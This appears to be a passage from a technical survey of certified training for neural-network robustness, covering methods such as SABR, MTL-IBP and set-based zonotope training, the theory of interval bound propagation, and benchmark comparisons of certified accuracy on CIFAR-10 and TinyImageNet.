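3. If a box of that radius around the attacked point would stick out of the perturbation set, move its centre inwards just far enough to fit. The attacked point stays inside the box.
4. Propagate the small box with IBP and compute the certified loss from the resulting bounds.

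At λ = 1, the small box fills the perturbation set, so SABR is ordinary IBP training. As λ approaches 0, the box shrinks to a point, so the method becomes adversarial training.

Reducing λ narrows the output box more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues prove that if the inputs to a layer's ReLUs are more often negative than positive, the average width of the outputs grows faster than the width of the inputs. This condition generally holds in trained networks.

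On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 26% of the ReLUs in an IBP-trained network were active on individual images, compared with 36% for SABR and 37% for adversarial training. Over the whole perturbation set, IBP bounds left 1.2% of the ReLUs unstable in the IBP-trained network, 3.7% in the SABR network and 65.5% in the adversarially trained one. By this measure of capacity, SABR therefore keeps nearly as many ReLUs active as adversarial training does, while leaving a verifier far fewer unstable ReLUs to split.

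Kaulen and colleagues describe another adjustment, ReLU shrinking, which multiplies the IBP bounds by a constant below 1 before each activation. This deliberately understates the width of the boxes and moves training further towards the adversarial loss.

### Mixing the two losses: MTL-IBP

De Palma and colleagues reach similar trade-offs with a simpler formula. MTL-IBP, where MTL stands for multi-task learning, runs an attack, propagates the full box with IBP, and adds the two losses:

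α × certified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss.

The adversarial loss is the loss at the point the attack found, so it is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, while the certified loss is an upper bound. The formula moves from the adversarial loss to the certified loss as α goes from 0 to 1. De Palma and colleagues call any loss with this property expressive and show that SABR's loss has it, with λ in the role of α. They built two further examples, one that mixes the margins before computing the loss and one that mixes the logarithms of the two losses. After careful tuning, all of these performed about equally well, which suggests that the exact formula matters less than being able to adjust the balance between the adversarial and certified losses.

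How heavily training should weight the interval bounds depends on the perturbation radius and on the verifier used afterwards. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, the best compromise between standard and certified accuracy came with α near 0.5 at radius 8/255, but between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255. At the smaller radius, branch and bound can prove robustness even when the intervals are fairly loose, so training needs to tighten them only slightly.

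The attack can require little computation. In most of their experiments, it takes a single step from a random starting point, while adversarial training usually needs several. Single-step adversarial training on its own risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack while its accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that adding an IBP component, in the variant that mixes logarithms, can prevent this.

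### Which losses are true upper bounds

The worked network shows how the losses compare when an attack misses the worst case. Suppose that at ε = 0.6 a weak attack stops at (1, −0.3), where the margin is 0.9, while the worst-case margin is 0.3. The table uses λ = 0.1 for SABR, α = 0.2 for MTL-IBP and β = 0.5 for CROWN-IBP.

| Loss | Margin used | Value | Always an upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
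| Clean | 1.5 | 0.201 | no |
| Adversarial | 0.9 | 0.341 | no |
| SABR | 0.66 | 0.417 | no |
| MTL-IBP | 0.9 and −0.7, as separate losses | 0.494 | no |
| True worst case | 0.3 | 0.554 | exact |
| CROWN-IBP | −0.25 | 0.826 | yes |
| IBP | −0.7 | 1.103 | yes |

The SABR and MTL-IBP losses are both below the true worst-case loss of 0.554. They are never lower than the adversarial loss, so this can happen only if the attack has missed the worst case, but there is no way to tell during training when it has. IBP and CROWN-IBP give true upper bounds when κ = 0. Once the clean loss is mixed in, only the certified part of the total is guaranteed to be an upper bound. The same applies to DiffAI's sum of a clean loss and a certified penalty.

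An unsound training loss does not make the final certificates unsound, because the verifier analyses the finished network without using that loss. IBP can verify networks trained with pure IBP, but using it to verify networks trained with SABR or MTL-IBP would lose most of the benefit of those training methods. Müller and colleagues trained networks with decreasing values of λ and certified each with three methods. As λ decreased, the share of inputs that IBP could certify fell quickly. The share certified by MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, first rose because the networks became more accurate, and fell only when training no longer constrained the bounds enough. De Palma and colleagues also certify their networks with branch and bound, using β-CROWN to bound the subproblems.

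Choosing α so that the training loss matches the true worst-case loss does not reliably produce the best network. De Palma and colleagues estimated the worst-case loss on held-out CIFAR-10 images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin. The best networks came from training losses that overestimated it at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

### Set-based training with zonotopes

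The methods so far compute a single loss from the bounds and minimize it. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) instead uses the whole set of possible outputs. It propagates a zonotope through the network and assigns a gradient to each point in the output zonotope. These gradients point towards the centre of the output set, so training shrinks the set directly.

At ε = 0.6 the zonotope for the worked network's margin was

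1.5 + 1.1e₂ + 0.092e₃ − 0.092e₄,

which ranges from 0.217 to 2.783. Pulling both ends towards 1.5 means reducing the size of the three coefficients. The largest, 1.1, measures how strongly the margin reacts to x₂, and the other two come from the error of enclosing the ReLUs. Shrinking the set therefore makes the network less sensitive and the enclosure more precise. A small set can still lie on the wrong side of the decision, so training must also put the centre in the right place.

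To make zonotopes practical for training, the method processes a batch at once and uses explicit formulas for the error at each activation. A polynomial-time zonotope analysis can then verify the trained networks without splitting the problem into cases.

The size of an output set does not depend on class labels, so the idea also suits networks that are not classifiers. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies it to barrier certificates, functions that separate the states a dynamical system can reach from the states it must avoid. A neural network represents the function, and set-based computation trains and verifies it at the same time. Besides affine maps, the method needs rules for adding two zonotopes and for enclosing the products of their elements.

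### Adversarial distillation

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in 2026, keeps the certified part of MTL-IBP and replaces the adversarial part with knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher has the same architecture as the student. It has already been adversarially trained, and its weights stay fixed.

For each image, PGD attacks the student to find a perturbed version. The teacher sees the unperturbed image and the student sees the perturbed one. The loss is

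(1 − α) × KL(teacher on x, student on perturbed x) + α × certified loss of the student.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. Melis and colleagues prove that the first term is, apart from a constant, the ordinary adversarial training loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label.

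Using the teacher's probabilities as the target instead of the correct label changes the gradients. Suppose the teacher gives an image of a cat probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the student gives the perturbed image 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The gradient for each score is the student's probability minus the target. With the teacher's probabilities as the target, the gradients are −0.2, 0.2 and 0, so training raises the cat score, lowers the dog score and leaves the fox score unchanged. With the correct label as the target, they are −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and training keeps pushing the student's probability for cat towards 1. The teacher's probabilities are a milder target, and one that a robust network has already attained on the unperturbed image.

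Unlike the adversarial loss, this first term is not a true lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the teacher can be wrong or unsure. Melis and colleagues call it a surrogate. The total is therefore not a true upper bound either, and a verifier must again certify the network after training. The interval computation does not use the teacher. An earlier method, CC-DIST, instead trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal features and uses IBP bounds in that comparison. When Melis and colleagues trained networks with both kinds of distillation in the same setting, matching the outputs gave certified accuracies up to 5.4 percentage points higher than matching the features. Apart from training the teacher beforehand, AD-CERT takes about as much computation as IBP and PGD training together, plus one forward pass through the teacher for each image.

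## Why loose bounds train better than tight ones

Training on IBP alone has usually given higher certified accuracy than training on zonotopes or linear bounds alone, even though IBP is the loosest of the common methods. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. A tighter bound brings the certified loss closer to the true worst-case loss, so one would expect training on it to produce better networks.

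Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained copies of the same network with five kinds of bounds and certified each copy with the kind used to train it. To compare tightness, they plotted the share of images each method could certify at each radius on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, then measured the area under the curve. A larger area means tighter bounds. One of the five, hBox, treats affine layers exactly, as zonotopes do, but encloses every unstable ReLU in a plain interval. CROWN-IBP here means the pure version, without the gradual switch to IBP.

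| Bounds in training | Tightness | Continuous loss? | Sensitivity | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network, and a close second in the sixth.

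The comparison with hBox shows that the problem with tighter bounds is in the search for weights. On any network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies, so a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. With gradient descent, however, hBox training did worse than IBP training by 3 percentage points on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10.

### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues trace the failure of tighter bounds in training to two properties of the loss as a function of the weights. The first is continuity, which can be illustrated by a network with one input x between −1 and 1, one trainable parameter w, and output ReLU(x + w) + 1. CROWN sets the slope of the ReLU's lower line to 0 or 1, depending on which end of the ReLU's input interval is further from zero. For w between −1 and 0, it picks slope 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. For w just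 above 0, it picks slope 1, and the lower bound is w. The bound therefore drops abruptly from 1 to 0 as w rises past 0.

Suppose the training loss is this bound, and training starts at w = 0.5. The gradient is 1, so gradient descent reduces w, and the loss falls towards 0. Then one step takes w below zero, and the loss jumps to 1, which the earlier gradients did not indicate. The loss no longer depends on w, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot bring w back above zero.

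hBox has jumps for a different reason. If two hidden units both compute ReLU(x + w), their difference is always 0. While the ReLUs are unstable, hBox treats them as unrelated, and for w just below 1 it bounds the difference below by almost −2. At w = 1 both ReLUs become stable, hBox recovers the exact relation, and the bound jumps to 0. IBP and DeepZ have no jumps. In DeepZ, the slope u/(u − l) tends to 1 as l approaches zero and to 0 as u does, so it meets the rules for stable ReLUs smoothly.

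Sensitivity, the second property, describes how complicated the bound becomes when the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient. The ends of the first layer's intervals change linearly with δ. IBP then only multiplies them by fixed weights, adds, and clips at zero, so its output bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN also use the slope u/(u − l), where both l and u depend on δ. Adding many such fractions produces a ratio of high-degree polynomials, which can have many local optima where training gets stuck. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues allows a degree of up to 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN, compared with 1 for IBP. This is a worst-case limit, but they also measured high sensitivity in DeepZ very early in real training.

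Every method that did worse than IBP has at least one of the two faults. This fits the explanation but doesn't show how much each fault matters, so Jovanović and colleagues also tested two deliberately worsened versions of IBP. The first widens every interval by a constant amount before each ReLU, which keeps the loss continuous. The second widens it by an amount that follows a sawtooth between zero and that constant, which makes the bounds tighter than in the first version but adds jumps to the loss. With a constant of 1, the first version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. The second certified 81.8% when it had few jumps, so the benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the harm from the jumps. With a thousand times as many jumps, its average fell to 57.0%, and results varied widely between runs.

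Repairing the tighter methods was difficult. Holding CROWN's lower slope constant at 1 removes the switch between slopes, but it loosens the bounds slightly and creates a new jump where a ReLU becomes inactive. None of the modifications that Jovanović and colleagues tried outperformed IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

A later approach leaves the bounds alone and changes the loss. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss L at weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

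L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ.

If the original loss L does not grow too fast, the smoothed loss provably has no jumps, is infinitely differentiable, and has less sharp local minima. The effect depends on σ, which sets the amount of smoothing. On a small convolutional network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5·10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5·10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

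The average has no simple formula, so the method must estimate its gradient. The first estimator, PGPE, draws random changes to the weights, computes the loss after adding each change and after subtracting it, and moves the weights towards the side with the lower loss. In the example above, if w = 0.05 and the change is 0.1, the loss is 0.15 after adding the change and 1 after subtracting it. PGPE therefore increases w, away from the jump, while following the ordinary gradient would decrease w.

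Balauca and colleagues trained the same small network in each setting with IBP and with DeepPoly, which gives the same bounds as CROWN. They certified all the networks with the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB, rather than verifying each one with the bound used to train it.

| Certified accuracy | IBP, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
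| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, DeepPoly overtook ordinary IBP training at the two small radii but not at the two large ones. Under PGPE, DeepPoly beat IBP in all four settings, reversing the usual ranking. The comparison with ordinary training is less controlled because only the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained weights, but PGPE also had short training schedules and little tuning. PGPE needs no gradient of the bound, so it can also train on α-CROWN, which raised certified accuracy on a very small MNIST network from 85.00% to 85.15%.

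PGPE requires hundreds of loss evaluations per step. The second estimator, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted weight settings, which only doubles the computation needed for training. RGS is a cruder approximation when the loss has jumps. For example, the gradients at w = 0.15 and w = −0.05 are 1 and 0, so RGS averages them to 0.5 and would still move w towards the jump. RGS nevertheless worked well on larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with 1.25 million parameters reached 59.34% certified accuracy with DeepPoly and RGS, compared with 56.36% with MTL-IBP.

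MTL-IBP reached 63.24% on a network with 17.2 million parameters, where DeepPoly training required too much computation to run. Training with a tight bound can now beat IBP at small radii when the networks are the same size, but IBP still does better overall because it can train bigger networks. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that discontinuity, roughness and sensitivity may not be the only causes of the paradox.

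### Propagation tightness

IBP training also succeeds because it changes the network until its IBP bounds are no longer loose. Mao and colleagues measure this by propagation tightness, the radius of the smallest output box divided by the radius that IBP computes. In a linear network, tightness can be computed from the weight matrices. The worked network without its ReLUs has a tightness of 2/4.

In a ReLU network, the tightness depends on the input. Within a small enough box around an input, each ReLU stays either active or inactive, so one can estimate the tightness by deleting the inactive units and applying the linear formula to the rest. On a small MNIST network, this estimate was within 0.5% of the exact value up to a radius of 0.05 and within 2.2% at 0.1.

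Before training, tightness is very low. In a two-layer linear network with random normal weights and d hidden units, the ratio of the smallest possible box's average radius to the IBP box's is about √(π/(2d)), which is 0.056 for d = 500. The d terms in each sum have random signs and mostly cancel, so their true sum grows like √d, while IBP's sum of absolute values grows like d. Tightness falls gradually with width but exponentially with depth. Six linear layers of 500 units would have a ratio of at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Rescaling the weights does not help, because it changes both radii by the same factor. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues therefore stops the boxes from growing but does not make them tighter.

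IBP training raises tightness, which Mao and colleagues prove for linear networks under certain conditions on the gradients. They also compared training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT uses no IBP bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty. They took the accuracies for these two methods from earlier publications.

| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness, 8/255 | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
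|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, standard accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, the network with the best certified accuracy has a tightness of only 0.033, because a branch-and-bound verifier can make up for loose intervals. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the best certified accuracy. High tightness is thus one way to make a network certifiable, but it sacrifices a lot of accuracy when the radius is small. In SABR, tightness depends mainly on the size of the small box that the method propagates, so shrinking that box recovers some of the lost accuracy.

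Requiring tight IBP bounds restricts a network's weights, which limits the functions it can compute. IBP is exact on a linear network only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. In a two-layer linear network with no zero weights, four paths through each hidden unit connect any two inputs to any two outputs. The product of these four path weights is a square, so it is positive. If IBP is exact, each path has the same sign as the overall effect of its input on its output, so the product of the four overall effects is also positive, and the signs of any three determine the fourth. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. The first layer of the worked network outputs both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which no such two-layer network could do with exact IBP bounds, because three of those effects are positive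 and one is negative.

Widening a network relaxes the restrictions more than deepening it does. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers, and in deeper networks tightness rose again while accuracy fell. When they widened a seven-layer network, up to 16 times the standard width, this share kept rising, though by less with each increase in width. On test images, wider networks had higher certified accuracy in almost every comparison, by at most about 1.2 percentage points.

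Narrow layers are a particular problem for boxes. Suppose images with very many pixels vary in only 100 independent directions. A linear layer with 100 units can compress them, and the next layer can restore them perfectly. But if the directions are randomly oriented, the smallest box around the restored image is on average about 8 times as wide as the original box, and the IBP box is about 64 times as wide.

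### What interval analysis can certify in principle

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that accurate networks can have tight interval bounds, even though IBP restricts the weights heavily. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose any error δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network for which, on every box of inputs in that set, the lower and upper bounds from IBP are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on that box. A box can be a single point, so the network also approximates f.

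The theorem works because different networks can compute the same function with different interval bounds. For example,

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

both equal 1 for negative x, fall to 0 at x = 1, and stay there. For x between 0 and 2, IBP bounds the first between −1 and 2. It bounds the second between 0 and 1, which is exact, because the outer ReLU cuts off the impossible negative values.

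Baader and colleagues build the general network from pieces with this property. They divide the range of f into thin horizontal slices and build a small network for each, whose output stays within the slice even under IBP. Each slice can therefore add at most its own height to the error. They arrange the small networks so that only four slices can lose precision on any box. Each small network is a sum of bumps, functions that equal 1 on one block of a fine grid over the inputs and drop to 0 just outside it.

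The grid makes the construction impractical. Splitting each pixel's range in two gives 2^784 cells for MNIST images. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to the sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, and shows that a cleverer construction could not, in general, avoid the exponential size efficiently. If a fast procedure could turn any network into an equivalent one with tight intervals, a single IBP pass on the result would give the original network's range of outputs. For outputs between 0 and 1, finding that range to within any error below 1/2 is harder than any NP-complete problem, assuming that coNP is not contained in NP. The same obstacle applies to zonotopes and any other domain. Certified training avoids it by searching for suitable weights from the start instead of converting arbitrary networks.

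### What it cannot

Allowing a small error δ is essential. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The output should be negative at the outer two and positive at the middle one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier such as 1 − |x| can be robust at every radius below 1. But there is no ReLU network, of any size or shape, for which IBP can prove robustness at every radius below 1.

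The proof uses the lemma that if two inputs give the same output, the IBP bounds for some box strictly inside the interval between them include that output. A network that is robust at every radius below 1 must change sign exactly at −1 and 1, so it outputs 0 at both points. The IBP bounds for some interval [a, b] with −1 < a and b < 1 therefore include 0. Any interval containing [a, b] has bounds at least as wide, so IBP also fails on some interval around 0 with a radius below 1.

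IBP loses precision when |x| is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −r and r, it gives 1 − |x| a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so it certifies x = 0 only for r below 0.5. By the theorem of Baader and colleagues, a better network can reach a radius of 0.99, and another can reach 0.999. No single network covers every radius below 1.

A second theorem of Mirman and colleagues applies at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. If points are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, no such network can have IBP certificates of radius α for all of them once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough. Ordinary approximation needs only one hidden layer, so certifying with intervals requires more depth than computing the function does.

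Tighter bounds reduce these limits but don't remove them. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, study which piecewise linear functions can be written as a ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every box. With one input, IBP can be exact for every function that only rises or only falls, but not for |x|. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for every convex function, including |x|. With two inputs, no ReLU network for the maximum of x and y has exact bounds on every box, even under the triangle relaxation. For example, if the maximum is written as y + ReLU(x − y) and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1, although evaluating the function at two corners of the box gives its true range. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex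 Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that methods that relax several ReLUs together are also incomplete in general, but become complete if one adds a polynomial number of carefully designed ReLUs to the network or splits the input set into convex pieces.

Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy. The three-point theorem is weak support for that, because benchmarks test one fixed radius on a finite set of images. As long as the perturbation sets of differently labelled images do not touch, some continuous function separates them with a margin, and there is a large enough network that IBP certifies on all of those images. The theorem rules out only a network that IBP certifies at every radius up to the point where the sets meet. In practice, however, the network that does exist may be far too large to build,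 gradient descent may not find it, and it may fail on images outside the set.

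## Accuracy and certified accuracy reached so far

### The usual test

Researchers compare certified training methods on a few small image-classification tasks. The main ones are CIFAR-10 (10 classes) at radii of 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet (200 classes, 64 by 64 pixel images) at 1/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to 8 in either direction. Many papers still report results on MNIST at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, but there is little room left for improvement.

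Most recent papers train the same network, CNN7. It has more than ten million parameters and seven convolutional and fully connected layers, with batch normalisation and a ReLU after each layer except the last. After training, a complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB runs for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the 10,000 test images, and an image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time.

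Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, also trained CNN7 without protection against perturbations. Its standard accuracy was 99.50% on MNIST, 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet.

### From 2019 to 2026

In 2019, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, reported a certified accuracy of 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, up from the previous best of 21.78%. The paper gives this result as a verified error of 67.96%, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. The network's standard accuracy, measured on unperturbed images, was 49.49%. At 2/255, certified accuracy was 50.02%.

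The same paper presented the first network with meaningful certificates on ImageNet, using photographs in 1,000 classes shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. For perturbations of up to 1/255, certified accuracy was 6.13%, compared with 0.1% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. Standard accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% after ordinary training. The network had 1.8 million hidden units, too many for an exact solver, so the certificates came from IBP alone.

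The 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues gives figures for six newer networks, all trained with MTL-IBP, which adds an adversarial loss to the IBP loss. Three use CNN7 and three use a wider version. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
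| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, certified accuracy has risen by 16 percentage points since 2019, and standard accuracy is within 8 points of that of an ordinarily trained CNN7. At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by only 3.5 points, and standard accuracy is still 34 points below that of ordinary training. Out of 100 images, the standard-width network at this larger radius misclassifies about 43, classifies 22 correctly without a certificate, and 35 correctly with one. On TinyImageNet, certified training lowers standard accuracy by about 7 points, but even the ordinarily trained network misclassifies more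 than half the images.

### Images the verifier could not settle

Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images. At 1,000 seconds each, these timeouts took about 830 hours of computation and produced no answer.

The timeouts also make it hard to compare the two widths at 2/255. The share of images on which a network is both correct and robust lies between its certified accuracy and the sum of certified accuracy and timeouts. This range is 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard network and 60.28% to 74.61% for the wide one. α,β-CROWN certified fewer images for the wide network but also refuted robustness on fewer, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two.

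Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used these networks to build the Challenging Certified Training benchmark for the 2026 competition. Kaulen sorted each network's images into four groups by how long α,β-CROWN had taken: up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, or a timeout. The benchmark contains ten images per network, two from each of the two faster groups and three from each of the two slower ones, for a total of 60.

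α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 queries in the competition, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. These shares say little about typical images, because the benchmark deliberately includes 18 that had already defeated α,β-CROWN, and the competition rules allowed an average of at most six minutes per query. The basic verifier SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as either of the two leading tools, but proved nothing. For these networks, then, a simple attack is enough to find the known counterexamples, and the difficulty lies in the proofs.

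### The same methods under equal conditions

Papers that introduce a new training method usually report better results than earlier methods achieved. The figures for the earlier methods often come from their original publications, which used different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. Mao and colleagues therefore reimplemented the main methods in one library, tuned the settings of each, and verified all the networks with MN-BaB.

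The new library also corrects a problem with batch normalisation in earlier code by setting the batch statistics only once per training step. Some earlier programs changed the statistics between computing the clean loss and the robust loss, so the two losses referred to slightly different networks. This made it impossible to train properly on a mixture of them.

Nearly every method improved, and plain IBP nearly matched the newer methods at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's published certified accuracy was 0.47 percentage points higher than IBP's. Under equal conditions the difference was 0.13 points, or 13 images out of 10,000. On MNIST at 0.3, the advantage of the best newer method shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 points. The newer methods remained clearly better at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP certified 64.41% of images and IBP certified 55.99%.

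Attacks give an upper bound on the certified accuracy that a better verifier could reach on the same networks. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network classified 67.69% of images correctly under every attack, so a better verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most 3.3 points. At 8/255, the corresponding figure was 36.02%, only 0.6 points above the certified 35.41%, so any substantial progress at this radius must come from better networks.

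The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues took six MNIST networks, each trained with a different certified method at a radius of 0.3, and counted how many of them had a certificate for each test image. Of the 10,000 images, 452 had a certificate for none of the networks and 9,180 had one for all six. If the networks failed independently, the expected counts would be almost zero and 6,816. Some images therefore seem inherently hard to certify, and combining several of these networks would gain little.

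Randomised smoothing is another way to obtain guarantees. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the votes to derive a guarantee that holds with high probability. The best version that Mao and colleagues cite certified at most 51.98% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255. Bound propagation is clearly ahead when the change to each pixel is limited, as it is here, although smoothing is better suited to limits on the overall size of a change.

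### Comparing whole trade-offs

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it uses only one network per method. Each method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the weight of the IBP loss in MTL-IBP or the size of the small box in SABR. In the results of Mao and colleagues at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network beats the SABR network on both measures, but they tuned mainly for certified accuracy, and SABR might do better if tuned for a different balance of the two measures.

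Kaulen and colleagues instead compared Pareto fronts. A configuration is on a method's Pareto front if no other configuration of that method does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. To find the fronts, they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next training settings. They used 300 training runs for each method, dataset and radius.

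Running a complete verifier on all of these networks would have taken too long, so the search estimated certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. Only networks on or near the front were verified with α,β-CROWN. The estimates ranked the networks on the front almost perfectly at 8/255. They were least reliable for MTL-IBP at 2/255, where their rank correlation with the final result was only 0.33, so the search may have missed some good configurations there.

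The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. Where Kaulen and colleagues list two configurations for a method, it shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Task | Method | Earlier publications | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
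| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
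| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At 2/255, SABR is a viable alternative to MTL-IBP. Another SABR configuration reached 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy, 2 points higher in standard accuracy and 0.4 points lower in certified accuracy than the best MTL-IBP network. On TinyImageNet, better settings alone raised SABR's certified accuracy by about 8 points and cut MTL-IBP's lead from 6.8 points to 1.8, so tuning accounted for much of the apparent difference between the methods.

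The older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, improved too when training again shifted gradually from the clean loss to the certified loss. Recent work had dropped this shift, which proved important for good trade-offs. CROWN-IBP gained almost 4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 and nearly 9 points of standard accuracy over the result of Mao and colleagues.

At 8/255, certified accuracy has stalled. The best figure in each of the three columns is between 35.3% and 35.5%, and plain IBP achieves the best figure in the last column. The combined front includes networks from all four methods. Standard accuracy has improved somewhat, but Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has been marginal since IBP training began. They recommend that future research concentrate on these radii.

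### Tuning on the test set

Most of these figures are probably higher than the methods would achieve on new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set. Among hundreds of runs, some will score well partly because their settings happen to suit those 10,000 images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones.

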